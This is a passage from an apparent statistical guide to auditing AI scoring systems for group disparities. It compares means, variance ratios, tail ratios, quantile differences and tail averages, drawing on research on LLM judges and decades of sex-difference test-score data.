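Most AI scores are on a bounded scale, where the mean limits how large the variance can be. If scores run from 0 to 100 and a group averages m, its variance is at most m(100 − m), so the largest possible standard deviation is 50 for a mean of 50 but only 14 for a mean of 98. For yes-or-no outputs, the mean determines the variance exactly.

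A ceiling can make a shift look like a difference in spread. If we move both groups in the shift case up by 45 points, A's underlying mean is 95 and B's is 92, both with a standard deviation of 10. If the system then records every score above 100 as 100, the ceiling affects 31% of A but only 21% of B. A's recorded scores have a mean of 93.0 and a standard deviation of 7.4, and B's have a mean of 90.8 and a standard deviation of 8.2. The ratio of B's variance to A's rises from 1 to 1.22, so an auditor might conclude that the system scores B more erratically, although the underlying distributions differ only by a shift of three points. Dividing by the mean increases the apparent difference, because the group with the higher mean now has the smaller spread, and the squared ratio of CVs is 1.28.

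When group means are near a limit of the scale, a variance ratio other than 1 is weak evidence that the groups differ in spread separately from their difference in means. For probabilities, an auditor can compare spreads after converting each probability p to ln[p/(1 − p)], which stretches out the crowded ends of the scale. No conversion can recover differences among people who all received the maximum score.

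### Comparing skewness and kurtosis

Skewness and kurtosis describe a distribution's shape. Skewness is the average cubed difference from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution and positive if the upper tail is longer. Kurtosis uses the fourth power, which gives extreme scores great weight, and authors often subtract 3 so that a normal distribution has an excess kurtosis of 0. In the example with the exponential distribution, B has a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6, so either statistic would reveal the difference in shape that the mean and variance miss.

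Pollo, Drobniak and colleagues, in *New approaches to meta-analyse differences in skewness, kurtosis, and correlation*, propose effect sizes for comparing two groups in this way. Each is a simple difference:

Δsk = skewness of group 1 − skewness of group 2

Δku = excess kurtosis of group 1 − excess kurtosis of group 2.

The researchers tested the estimates in simulations with 10 to 500 members per group, repeating each scenario 2,500 times. The skewness difference performed fairly well. Its estimates were noticeably biased only with fewer than 20 to 30 members per group, and its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The standard formula for its uncertainty assumes normality and was consistently biased, so the researchers recommend the jackknife, which recalculates the statistic with each member left out in turn. The kurtosis difference did worse, as its 95% intervals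 often contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and larger samples didn't fix that.

They advise using both statistics only with at least 50 members per group and only for continuous variables, because the statistics can become extreme when a variable has few distinct values. This rules out most ratings from 1 to 5. An auditor also needs the individual scores, since published studies rarely report skewness or kurtosis.

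An illustrative analysis compared male and female mice in a large international dataset. Males had more fat and heavier hearts on average, and their values mostly varied more. The average sex differences in skewness and kurtosis were close to zero, though individual laboratories and strains showed differences in both directions. Similarly, a difference in shape that an audit finds with one model and one set of inputs might not recur with another.

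In the upper-tail case, B's skewness is −0.26 and its excess kurtosis is −0.20, while both are 0 for A. By the normal-theory formulas, an auditor would need roughly 1,400 people per group to detect the difference in skewness and about 9,000 to detect the difference in kurtosis. Skewness therefore requires slightly fewer people than the variance ratio here, and it also suggests which tail to examine. But both statistics are zero for any normal distribution, so they miss the disparities in the shift and spread cases. They are worth reporting alongside the mean and variance when there is plenty of data, but not in place of them.

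### Spread between inputs and spread between runs

With people's test scores, spread mostly reflects differences between people. A language model adds another source, because it can give the same résumé a 70 on one run and an 80 on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two, using a standard identity:

total variance = variance between inputs of their average scores + average variance between runs on the same input.

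The meaning of a variance ratio depends on whether the extra variance is between résumés or between runs of the same résumé. Suppose group A's total variance of 100 consists of 64 between résumés and 36 between runs. Group B's total of 144, as in the spread case, could be 64 between résumés and 80 between runs, or 108 between résumés and 36 between runs. In the first version, scores vary as much between B's résumés as between A's but are less consistent across runs, so chance affects B's applicants more. In the second, scores are equally consistent across runs for both groups but vary more between B's résumés.

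An auditor needs to score each résumé more than once to distinguish the two versions. If the auditor averages ten scores per résumé, the variance between runs falls to a tenth. The variance ratio then drops to 1.07 in the first version and rises to 1.65 in the second.

The share of variance that comes from repeated runs also depends on what the auditor measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that variation within a model accounted for about 11% of the variance in how original its ideas were, but 34% in how many ideas it produced.

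*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) applies the same separation to disparity. It arranges a system's decisions on complaints in a grid, with one row per complaint and one column for each of 36 personas, which differ in characteristics such as age and education. Even if personas had no effect, their average outcomes would differ slightly by chance, so the study subtracts the expected noise before calculating the standard deviation of the persona effects. It then divides the result by the corresponding figure for complaints. It measures arbitrariness separately, as the probability that two versions of one complaint in different styles get different decisions about money, and a system can score high on one measure and low on the other.

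An unstable system can even leave both groups with the same distribution. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million short summaries of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, with eight combinations of race and gender. Two of the models then rated the applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. When these judges read the full résumés, they scored some groups consistently higher than others. When they read only the one evaluative sentence from each summary, those differences disappeared or became negligible, but scores for the same résumé varied more across its eight names. The share of résumés whose scores differed by two points or more rose from 5% to 14% with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and from 8% to 21% with Gemma, an open model from Google.

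Since no group did consistently better, neither d nor the variance ratio would have detected this. Nghiem and colleagues also ran every prompt twice with the same name, and measured how assertive and how subjective the evaluative sentences were. Of the cases in which changing the name made a large difference, 72% to 88% were also unstable when the name stayed the same, so the names mostly added to instability that was already there. Without the repeated runs, an auditor would have attributed all of it to the names.

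### Do models write about some groups more uniformly?

Several studies test whether a model's texts about one group resemble each other more than its texts about another. They usually convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. This amounts to comparing variances. If the embeddings all have length 1, the average similarity of all pairs equals 1 minus the embeddings' total variance, so greater similarity means less spread.

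In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) found that ChatGPT's texts about racial minorities were more alike than its texts about White Americans. Its texts about women were also slightly more alike than its texts about men.

*Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (Lee and Jeon, 2025) extended the comparison to six models. Each model wrote 30-word stories about Black men, Black women, White men and White women from 200 prompt templates. In five of the six models, stories about Black people were more alike than stories about White people, and in five, stories about women were more alike than stories about men. The exceptions were Chocolatine for race and a version of Microsoft's phi-4 for gender. The order of the four groups was the same for all three OpenAI models, with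 stories about White men the most varied and stories about Black women the least.

These differences are unlikely to arise because the models choose their words less randomly when they write about some groups. Lee and Jeon tested this by measuring how evenly each model spread its probability over the 20 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). They found no gender difference in any model and clear race differences in only two. Those race differences were about 5% of the usual level and in opposite directions. However, an average over words can't show whether the alternative tokens would have led to different stories or only to different phrasing.

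Lee (2025), in *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, changed the randomness directly by varying temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. GPT-4o mini wrote 50-word stories about computer-generated faces, 3,000 at each of five temperatures. At every temperature, stories about women were more alike than stories about men, by at least 0.26 standard deviations of the similarity scores. The race gap was smaller. It was at least 0.05 at the four lower temperatures and reversed to −0.06 at the highest. At a temperature of 0, repeated runs on one face should produce nearly the same story, so the gender gap there probably comes more from differences between faces than between runs.

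These findings are fairly consistent in direction but not in size. The gender gap was slight in the 2024 study, but larger than the race gap in Lee's. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and a model that writes uniform stories may not give uniform scores, so we can't infer from these results the variance ratio in a current model's ratings of applicants.

Simulated survey respondents can be compared more directly with real people, who have answered the same questions. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), GPT-4 and Meta's largest Llama model answered questions about abortion and immigration as members of many demographic subgroups. In 80% of the subgroups, fewer than 5% of the simulated people departed from the most common answer. The same was true in 40% and 30% of subgroups for two smaller Llama models, which was similar to the real survey.

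Too little spread within groups makes the differences between them look larger. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in answers simulated by models. A model could produce this result by exaggerating the gaps between groups' average answers or by making each group's members too alike. If the gaps between the averages were realistic, the variance within groups would have to be 14 to 20 times smaller than in the real data, and d between any two groups would be roughly four times too large.

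## What do test-score data show about gaps that averages hide?

Researchers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether boys' and girls' abilities vary by different amounts. They haven't settled the question, but their work has produced means, variances and counts of the highest and lowest scorers on the same tests for several large groups of young people. We can use these data to check how well the means and variances predict the tails.

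### Six American surveys

Much of the early evidence came from selective samples. In the early 1980s, researchers reported 13 boys for every girl among the top maths scorers in an American talent search, which invited able pupils to take a difficult test. Hedges and Nowell point out that researchers can't tell from such a sample whether the imbalance comes from boys' higher average, their wider spread of scores, or more boys choosing to enter. They therefore reanalysed six surveys from 1960 to 1992 that used national probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection.

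In most school subjects, the average differences between girls and boys were small. Girls did slightly better in reading and boys slightly better in maths. Boys' scores had larger variance in all but two of the tests, usually by 3 to 15%.

NELS:88 followed American eighth-graders from 1988 and tested them again in 1992. On its maths test, the standardized mean difference was only 0.03 in favour of boys, and the variance ratio was 1.06. An auditor wouldn't worry about either number, yet there were 1.34 boys per girl in the top 10% of scorers and 1.64 in the top 5%.

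A normal model with the same d and variance ratio predicts a much smaller imbalance. With equal numbers of boys and girls, and all scores scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the boys have a mean of 0.015 and a standard deviation of 1.014, and the girls have a mean of −0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.985. The top 5% begins at 1.645, which is 1.61 standard deviations above the boys' mean and 1.68 above the girls'. About 5.4% of boys and 4.6% of girls score higher than that, so the model predicts about 1.2 boys per girl.

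The observed ratio has a standard error of 0.18, which gives a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 2.0. Chance could explain part of the discrepancy, because d and the variance ratio are estimates too. If both were at the top of their own 95% intervals, the model would predict about 1.4. But the model also does badly in the other three subjects that NELS:88 tested:

| NELS:88 subject | d (boys − girls) | Variance ratio (boys ÷ girls) | Boys per girl in top 5%, normal model | Boys per girl in top 5%, observed |
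|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.03 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.64 |
| Science | 0.11 | 1.14 | 1.6 | 2.50 |
| Social studies | 0.04 | 1.14 | 1.4 | 1.74 |
| Reading | −0.09 | 1.16 | 1.1 | 0.83 |

The same pupils took all four tests, so the four failures aren't independent. Still, they suggest that the normal model went wrong by spreading a group's extra variance evenly between the two tails. In maths, the surplus of boys was only at the top, and the bottom 10% had 0.97 boys per girl. In reading, the surplus was at the bottom, where there were 1.75 boys per girl against a predicted 1.4. The variance ratio was above 1 in both subjects, so it couldn't show which tail had the surplus.

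The normal model works well in other surveys. Among high-school seniors tested in 1980, boys led in maths by 0.22 standard deviations, and the ratio of boys' variance to girls' was 1.16. The model predicts 2.05 boys per girl in the top 5%, and the observed ratio was 2.06. So mean and variance are sometimes enough to predict the tail, but the only way to know whether they are enough for a particular data set is to count the people in its tail.

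Farther into the tail, the data show larger disparities but are less reliable. Project Talent, which tested 73,425 American 15-year-olds in 1960, had a d of 0.12 and a variance ratio of 1.20 in maths. The number of boys per girl was 1.3 in the top 10% (the normal model predicts 1.5), 1.5 in the top 5% (predicted 1.8), 2.1 in the top 3% (predicted 2.0) and 7.0 in the top 1% (predicted 2.5). Many of the Project Talent ratios equal one small whole percentage divided by another (1.33 is 12/9 and 1.50 is 6/4), so the 7.0 may be much less precise than it looks. The imprecision is even more extreme for a test of car repair and workshop knowledge in another of the surveys, which had 464 boys per girl in the top 5%, with a standard error of 702.

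The surveys also show how a shrinking average gap can hide a nearly constant gap among top scorers. Between 1977 and 1992, boys' average lead in science among American 17-year-olds fell by almost a third, from 0.33 to 0.23 standard deviations, though the drop is small enough to be chance. The variance ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.20 over the same period. If the scores were normally distributed, the two changes would have nearly cancelled out at the top, with 2.3 boys per girl in the top 5% in 1977 and 2.2 in 1992.

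### Testing a whole country

Even a national sample can miss people, and older teenagers have already dropped out of school or chosen different courses. *Population sex differences in IQ at age 11* (Deary, Thorpe and colleagues, 2003) avoided most of these problems by using a survey that tried to test every child in Scotland born in 1921. The survey reached 87,498 of them, over 95%, on or shortly after 1 June 1932, and the scores of 79,376 were usable.

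Girls had a mean IQ of 100.64 and boys had a mean of 100.48. This difference of about 0.01 standard deviations was not statistically significant, even with 40,000 children of each sex. But boys' scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 14.9 compared with 14.1 for girls, a variance ratio of 1.12. Girls slightly outnumbered boys between 90 and 115, while there were about 1.4 boys per girl between 50 and 60 and between 130 and 140.

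This is a milder version of the spread case, where the variance ratio is 1.44. It also doesn't quite fit the normal model, which predicts about 1.65 boys per girl in the lowest band and 1.25 in the highest.

*Sex Differences in Variability in General Intelligence* gives a likely reason. It analyses two population-wide surveys of Scottish 11-year-olds and finds that scores were not normally distributed. They varied less in the upper range than in the lower, and the most common score was about 105 although the mean was 100. The paper proposes that the scores are a mixture of two roughly normal distributions, one for ordinary variation in intelligence and one for the effects of genetic and environmental conditions that cause intellectual disability.

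The variance ratio can be misleading about top scores when one group's distribution is a mixture. Suppose that girls' scores are normal with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that boys' scores would be the same except that some difficulty lowers the scores of a random tenth of them by 15 points. The boys' mean falls to 48.5 and their variance rises from 100 to about 120, for a variance ratio of 1.2. A normal model with these numbers puts 2.5% of boys at 70 or above, compared with 2.3% of girls, but only 2.1% of boys actually score that high. The boys' extra variance comes entirely from low scores, so a model that treats it as symmetrical wrongly predicts a larger share of top scorers among boys than among girls.

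Low scores can't fully explain why boys' scores varied more in Scotland, because they also varied more above the most common score. But *Sex Differences in Variability in General Intelligence* concludes that this extra variation did not appear to account for sex differences in high-level achievement.

### International surveys since 1995

Three international programmes have since tested representative samples in many countries. PISA tests 15-year-olds in reading, maths and science. TIMSS tests younger and older pupils in maths and science, and PIRLS tests primary-school reading. The rounds from 1995 to 2012 provide 1,654 comparisons between boys and girls, each covering one subject and one group of pupils in one country. Boys' scores had the larger variance in 93% of them, and the difference was statistically significant in 48%. Girls' scores had a significantly larger variance in two comparisons.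 The average ratio of boys' variance to girls' was 1.14.

The average gap was often a poor guide to the gap among the weakest or strongest pupils. In secondary-school reading, girls led by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. The gap was wider at the 5th percentile, where the score that 5% of girls fall below was higher than the equivalent score for boys by 0.56 on average and by 0.58 in PISA 2012. In secondary-school maths, boys led by only 0.07 on average, but their lead was larger at the 95th percentile, reaching 0.24 in PISA 2003. At the low end, the maths gap was near zero or favoured girls.

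Here the mean and variance explain most of the pattern. For two normal groups, the gap at any percentile is

gap in means + z × (difference in standard deviations),

where z is the percentile's position on a standard normal curve, −1.645 for the 5th and 1.645 for the 95th. In secondary-school reading the variance ratio was 1.19, so boys' standard deviation was larger by about 0.09 pooled standard deviations. Girls' predicted lead is 0.40 + 0.14 = 0.54 at the 5th percentile, close to the observed 0.56, and 0.26 at the 95th.

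In maths, where the variance ratio averages about 1.12, the same formula gives boys a lead of 0.16 at the 95th percentile and girls a lead of 0.02 at the 5th. The 0.24 gap in PISA 2003 was larger, but it was the largest in any round, and the formula uses averages over all rounds.

*Student performance in PISA 2025*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs PISA, reports almost no gender gap in average science scores across OECD member countries. But girls were 12 points ahead among the lowest-achieving pupils, and boys were 10 points ahead among the highest-achieving. The OECD estimates that pupils of this age gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, so each gap is roughly half a year's progress. The average hides both gaps because they are in opposite directions.

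Official reports increasingly cover more than the gap in average scores. For England, *PISA 2025* (2026), by the Oxford University Centre for Educational Assessment and UCL Institute of Education, also compares girls and boys at the 10th and 90th percentiles in each subject.

### How grades differ from tests

Teachers' grades resemble an AI judge's ratings more than multiple-choice test scores do, because teachers and AI judges both evaluate somebody's work. In 227 studies covering about 1.6 million school and university students, girls and women had grades that averaged 6.3% higher than those of boys and men, with a coefficient of variation 10.8% lower.

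About half of that 10.8% comes from the higher mean in the denominator. The rest comes from a standard deviation about 5% smaller for female students, which corresponds to a male-to-female variance ratio of roughly 1.11, close to the ratio in the test data.

Similar variance ratios had different consequences at the top, however. In school science and maths, girls' grades averaged 3.1% higher, which roughly offset boys' wider spread. In simulations based on these figures, the top 10% had equal numbers of girls and boys. In other subjects, where girls led by 7.8%, they made up most of the top 10%. The variance ratio alone might have suggested more boys at the top in both cases. Grades may also understate differences among the very best pupils, because no one can score above the highest grade.

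In British degree results, whether men or women did better depends on the cut-off. Deary and colleagues report national figures from the mid-1990s to 2001, when degrees were ranked as first, upper second, lower second and third class, with a pass below those. About 55% of women and 48% of men got an upper second or better, but 8.2% of men got a first, compared with 7.0% of women. Men were also more likely to get a third or a pass (9.5%, compared with 5.1% of women). If an employer had raised its requirement from an upper second to a first, the group excluded at the higher rate would have changed from men to women.

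### Groups other than the sexes

Nearly all research on variance and tails in test scores compares boys with girls, but PISA 2025 does compare pupils by socio-economic status. In science, 37% of disadvantaged pupils were low performers, compared with 12% of advantaged pupils. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, their means would have to differ by about 0.84 standard deviations to produce those shares. A difference that large would be obvious from the averages alone.

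Overall averages are less informative about how the gap has changed. Between 2022 and 2025, the socio-economic gap in science narrowed because advantaged pupils' scores fell by 8 points while disadvantaged pupils' scores were stable. In reading, advantaged pupils lost 20 points and disadvantaged pupils lost 4. Similarly, a developer who reports a smaller d after updating an AI system may have raised one group's scores or lowered the other's. Reporting each group's mean would show which happened, since d alone doesn't.

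There is a little evidence that sex differences in the tail vary with ethnicity. The Tech's *Intelligence variability is not gender-dependent* (2011), a column in a student newspaper, cites results from Minnesota's state maths tests. At the 99th percentile there were 2.06 boys per girl among White pupils but 0.91 among Asian-American pupils. The column doesn't give the number of pupils, so 0.91 may not be distinguishable from 1. But if the difference between the ethnic groups is real, a single tail ratio for all pupils would be wrong for both groups.

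### What is still in dispute?

Selective samples matter less than they used to, because the Scottish survey and the national surveys show that boys can outnumber girls among top scorers without any selection. The ratio is usually much smaller than the 13 to 1 in the talent search.

Test design is harder to rule out. A test whose questions all favoured one sex would shift that sex's mean, but to make boys more common at both extremes, a test would need easy questions on which boys did worse and hard ones on which they did better. Deary and colleagues looked for this pattern in the answers of 500 boys and 500 girls and didn't find it, but they examined only one test. On another ability test, more boys may have reached the highest scores because the publishers added maths questions that needed less reading. In the surveys from 1995 to 2012, boys' variance was significantly larger in 64% of comparisons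 from PISA but only 33% from TIMSS and PIRLS. The surveys also test pupils of different ages, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the tests themselves.

Critics also argue that greater male variability is not universal. The Tech notes that in about a third of the 50 countries in TIMSS 2003, the difference in variance was not significant or girls had the larger variance. The variance ratios in the Netherlands and Denmark were 1.00 and 0.99. These are fair examples of equal spread, but a non-significant result in one country is weak evidence that its true ratio is 1. If the true ratio were 1 everywhere, girls would have had the larger variance in about half of the 1,654 comparisons, but they had it in only 7%.

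The size of the difference varies considerably between countries. When researchers added later rounds and averaged the results for each country, the variance ratio in maths ranged from 0.96 in Algeria to 1.43 in Saudi Arabia. In reading, it ranged from 0.96 in Algeria to 1.75 in Saudi Arabia. Characteristics of the countries and tests explained 31% of the variation in the ratio for maths and 54% for reading.

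The gap in means best predicted boys' relative variance, which was larger where girls did better on average. Earlier rounds show the same relationship, with a correlation of 0.42. One possible reason, as in the example of the boys whose scores fell by 15 points, is that a minority of boys who struggle badly lower the boys' mean and raise their variance at the same time. If so, the variance ratio partly measures the same problem as the gap in means, and an auditor shouldn't count a change in both as two separate findings.

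Proposed causes include genes on the sex chromosomes, conditions in the womb and evolutionary pressures on males. Others are social, such as narrower roles for women, pressure on girls to conform, and differences in the courses that pupils take. Biology alone does not easily explain the variation between countries. The social evidence is also mixed. Boys' relative variance tended to be smaller where more women took part in the economy, but larger in maths and science where women's educational attainment was higher. Hedges and Nowell thought experience and socialisation were the likely source of differences in ability, but acknowledged that their data provided little evidence on the question. Deary and colleagues warn that the causes may differ between high and low scorers.

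A variance ratio of 1.12 has the same effect on the number of people above a cut-off whether it comes from biology, schooling or a badly designed test. The cause does matter for deciding whether the disparity is unfair and what to do about it.

### When was the average enough?

Averages work well when a gap is large and roughly the same size throughout the distribution. In 1988, for example, American girls led boys in writing by an average of 0.61 standard deviations, with a variance ratio of 1.03. If the scores were normally distributed, girls led by about 0.64 at the 5th percentile and 0.59 at the 95th, both close to the average.

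In a 1980 test of coding speed, which measures how quickly people match words to numbers, young women's average was 0.43 standard deviations higher than young men's (d = 0.43), and the variance ratio was 0.98. The ratio predicted from d alone was 0.40 men per woman in the top 5%, close to the observed 0.38. The prediction was less accurate in the lowest 10%, where a normal model gives about 2.1 men per woman and the observed ratio was 1.6. Even so, the difference in averages was enough to reveal the disparity and its direction.

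Pupils' strongest subjects, relative to their own overall results, also differ by sex in much the same way at different levels of achievement. In PISA 2012, 2015 and 2018, maths was the strongest subject for 28% of girls and 46% of boys among both the top 5% and the bottom 5% of pupils. Reading was the strongest subject for 42% of girls and 13% of boys in the top group, and for 44% and 16% in the bottom group. An average over all pupils would therefore not have been misleading about the top group.

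### What carries over to scores from AI systems?

The relationship between means, variances and tails is mathematical, so it applies to AI scores as well as pupils' scores. NELS:88 also gives a practical reason not to rely on the normal model. Its tests were carefully designed and had many possible scores, yet the normal model underestimated the number of boys at the top in three of four subjects. A language model's ratings are often cruder. If a language model used as a judge gives a third of all answers the maximum rating, nobody can tell from the scores which answers are in the top 5%.

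AI scores need not show the same differences in spread as human test scores, in either direction or size. In an audit that changes only the name on a résumé, the men and women have identical qualifications, so any difference in spread comes from the system's response to the names or from chance. There is no reason to expect a variance ratio of 1.14 there, or a larger variance for men. In an audit of real applicants, a system that scored everybody accurately would reproduce any differences in spread the applicants already had. Software that imitates human markers, such as the program Texas uses for school tests, can pass on differences from both the pupils' work and the markers' judgements.

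Human data also show that even a small difference in spread can be consequential. An audit with 500 people per group is large enough to easily detect the difference in the spread case, but it would usually miss a variance ratio of 1.14. If scores are normally distributed, detecting that ratio with 80% probability takes about 1,800 people per group.

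## How can a gap in the tails be measured directly?

An auditor who has the individual scores can count how many people in each group score very high or very low. Means and variances give only an indirect estimate of those counts.

### Counting people beyond a cut-off

To calculate a tail ratio, the auditor first chooses a cut-off c and decides whether a score exactly equal to c counts as beyond it. The next step is to count the members of group A who score c or more, k_A, and divide by the number of A's members in the sample, n_A. Repeating this for group B and dividing one share by the other gives

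TR(c) = (k_A/n_A) / (k_B/n_B).

Dividing by the sample sizes matters when they are unequal. If 23 of 1,000 people from A and 3 of 400 from B score 70 or above, A has nearly eight times as many people in the tail as B. But the shares are 2.3% and 0.75%, so the tail ratio is 3.1.

In the upper-tail case, 2.28% of A and 0.62% of B score 70 or above, so the tail ratio is 3.7, while d is 0.03. At a cut-off of 60, the two shares are equal and the ratio is 1. An auditor who checked only that cut-off would wrongly conclude that the system treats the two groups' high scorers alike.

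The ratio has no finite value if the sample contains nobody from B beyond the cut-off. This happened to Hedges and Nowell with several science and vocational tests, where no girls scored in the top 3% or 1%. An auditor can avoid the problem by reporting what percentage of the tail would come from A if the groups were the same size, which is 79% in the upper-tail case at 70. Del Giudice (2023) points out in *The S-Index* that such percentages are much less sensitive to sampling error, since a rise in the ratio from 20 to 200 moves the percentage only from 95% to 99.5%. For the same reason, a real tenfold change is easy to overlook.

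### Where to put the cut-off

The cut-off can be a fixed score, a percentile of everybody's scores pooled together, or a percentile of one group's scores. In the upper-tail case these give quite different ratios, even when all the percentiles are the 95th:

| Cut-off | Score | Share of A | Share of B | Tail ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | 70.0 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 3.7 |
| Pooled 95th percentile, groups of equal size | 64.7 | 7.1% | 2.9% | 2.5 |
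| Pooled 95th percentile, B a tenth of the sample | 66.1 | 5.4% | 1.7% | 3.1 |
| A's 95th percentile | 66.4 | 5.0% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| B's 95th percentile | 63.7 | 8.6% | 5.0% | 1.7 |

A fixed cut-off score is the easiest to explain, but results may stop being comparable when the developer updates the system. If a new version gives everybody five more points, a cut-off of 70 will include people in both groups who previously scored 65. A pooled percentile adjusts for this, but it depends on the mix of people in the sample, as the second and third rows show. Hedges and Nowell could use pooled percentiles safely because they weighted their samples to match the national population.

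A percentile of one group doesn't depend on the mix of groups, but the auditor has to choose which group to use. Del Giudice (2022), in *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities*, describes a convention that puts the cut-off a stated number of standard deviations above the mean of whichever group has the lower mean. He prefers using the same group every time. That seems better for audits too, because when d is as small as 0.03, chance could easily change which group has the lower mean between samples.

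Some percentiles don't exist on a coarse scale. On a short test, two wrong answers might put a pupil at the 96th percentile and three at the 93rd, with nothing in between. Hedges and Nowell used the nearest available score, so a few of their "top 5%" ratios are for the top 3%. They marked the affected results.

### Ratios, differences and the other side of the cut-off

An auditor can also subtract the two shares instead of dividing them, which can change which disparity looks larger. With a cut-off of 50 in the shift case, 50.0% of A and 38.2% of B pass, a ratio of 1.3 and a difference of 11.8 percentage points. With a cut-off of 70 in the upper-tail case, the ratio is 3.7 but the difference is only 1.7 points. The upper-tail case is much worse by the ratio, but the shift case is about seven times as bad by the difference, because 118 fewer of every 1,000 members of B pass than would at A's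 rate, compared with 17 fewer in the upper-tail case.

The ratio also depends on whether the auditor compares those who pass or those who fail. In the shift case:

| Cut-off | A's pass rate ÷ B's | B's fail rate ÷ A's | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.11 | 1.52 | 8.3 |
| 50 | 1.31 | 1.24 | 11.8 |
| 60 | 1.64 | 1.07 | 6.2 |
| 70 | 2.12 | 1.01 | 1.2 |

If an employer lowered the cut-off from 60 to 40, the groups' pass rates would move closer together in relative terms and their fail rates further apart, even though the scores had not changed. Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, describes this as a general pattern: the rarer an outcome is, the larger the relative gap in experiencing it tends to be, and the smaller the relative gap in avoiding it. Thomas and Hettmansperger (2017), in *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX*, treat the pass-rate and fail-rate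 ratios as tail ratios for opposite ends of the distribution. If each ratio is written as B's rate over A's, both can rise as the cut-off falls, with the pass ratio moving towards 1 and the fail ratio away from it.

The pattern can make a successful reform look like a failure. Schield's *Statistical Literacy* gives the example of public schools in St. Paul, Minnesota, which began suspending pupils for fewer kinds of behaviour. Suspension rates fell for both Black and White pupils, but the ratio between them rose from 6.2 to 7.6. Similarly, if the developer of a content filter raised the deletion threshold so that fewer comments from every group were deleted, the ratio of deletion rates would probably rise.

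Reporting both ratios solves part of the problem, because together they determine the difference. Talih, Moonesinghe and Huang, in *Measuring the Magnitude of Health Inequality between Two Population Subgroup Proportions*, give the formula

difference = (R − 1)(R′ − 1) / |RR′ − 1|,

where R is the ratio of the rates of having an outcome and R′ is the ratio, taken the other way up, of the rates of not having it. For the shift case at 50, this is (0.31 × 0.24)/0.62, or 0.12. But it is simpler to report the two shares themselves, since readers can then work out whichever comparison they want.

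According to Schield, Scanlan recommends a measure that stays the same when only the cut-off moves. It converts each group's share into a position on a standard normal curve and subtracts one position from the other. In the shift case, the measure is 0.3 at every cut-off. In the upper-tail case, it is 0 at 60 but 0.5 at 65 and 70. The shares at 70 correspond to 2.0 and 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the difference of half a standard deviation equals the five points that the system took away. The conversion relies on a normal curve, but comparing percentiles can find the five points without relying on that curve.

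### Comparing scores at the same percentile

A tail ratio compares the shares of two groups at the same score. A quantile difference compares their scores at the same share:

D(q) = Q_A(q) − Q_B(q),

where Q_A(q) is the score that a share q of group A falls at or below. Both come from the same pair of cumulative distribution curves. The tail ratio uses the vertical gap between the curves and the quantile difference is the horizontal gap.

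| A's score minus B's | 5th percentile | 50th | 90th | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift case | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Spread case | 3.3 | 0 | −2.6 | −3.3 | −4.7 |
| Upper-tail case | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 5.0 |

The shift function plots these differences across all the percentiles, or often just the nine deciles. Of the three worked cases, the shift case gives a flat line at 3, the spread case gives a line that slopes down through zero at the median, and the upper-tail case gives a line that stays at zero and then climbs. *Risk factors for childhood obesity* uses a closely related plot to tell whether a risk factor goes with higher body mass index among all children or only among the heaviest. That plot shows the average of the two groups' scores at each percentile on the horizontal axis and the difference between them on the vertical axis.

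Software usually calculates confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples at random from the original one and recalculating the differences each time. The R function *shifthd* draws 200 samples by default. An auditor who tests many percentiles should allow for the chance that one will look significant by luck.

Researchers sometimes align the two groups' means before plotting so that any slope reflects a difference in spread, as in *Greater male than female variability in regional brain structure across the lifespan*. In an audit, aligning the means would remove the entire disparity if the groups' scores differ only by a constant shift, so the auditor should also plot the unaligned scores.

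Unlike tail ratios, quantile differences are in the units of the score and don't become infinite when one group has nobody above a cut-off. They are also easy to report in a sentence or a small chart. *Gender differences in variability and extreme scores in an international context* charts the results of the international surveys from 1995 to 2012 this way.

However, a quantile difference doesn't measure the effect on any particular person. In the upper-tail case, every score the system changes falls by 5 points, yet the difference at the 95th percentile is 2.8 points. The lowered scores land among other people's scores and change the ranking, so the people at B's 95th percentile are not the ones who would have been there without the disparity. Only an audit with matched inputs can measure the individual changes.

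### Averaging the scores in the tail

A single percentile contains no information about the scores beyond it. The average score beyond a percentile does. Statisticians call it the expected shortfall, a name from finance, where it measures the average loss in the worst cases. Li, Zhang and He (2026), in *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization*, define it for the upper tail as

v(τ) = E[Y | Y ≥ q(τ)] = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ q(α) dα,

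where q(τ) is the score at percentile τ and the integral runs from τ to 1. The second version shows that the gap between two groups' tail averages is the average of their quantile differences over the whole tail.

The top 5% of group A average 70.6. In the shift case, the top 5% of B average 67.6, so the gap is 3 points, the same as everywhere else in the distribution. In the spread case, B's top 5% average 74.8, and the gap is 4.1 points in B's favour. In the upper-tail case, B's top 5% average 66.3, a gap of 4.3 points, compared with 2.8 at the 95th percentile and 0.3 between the overall means.

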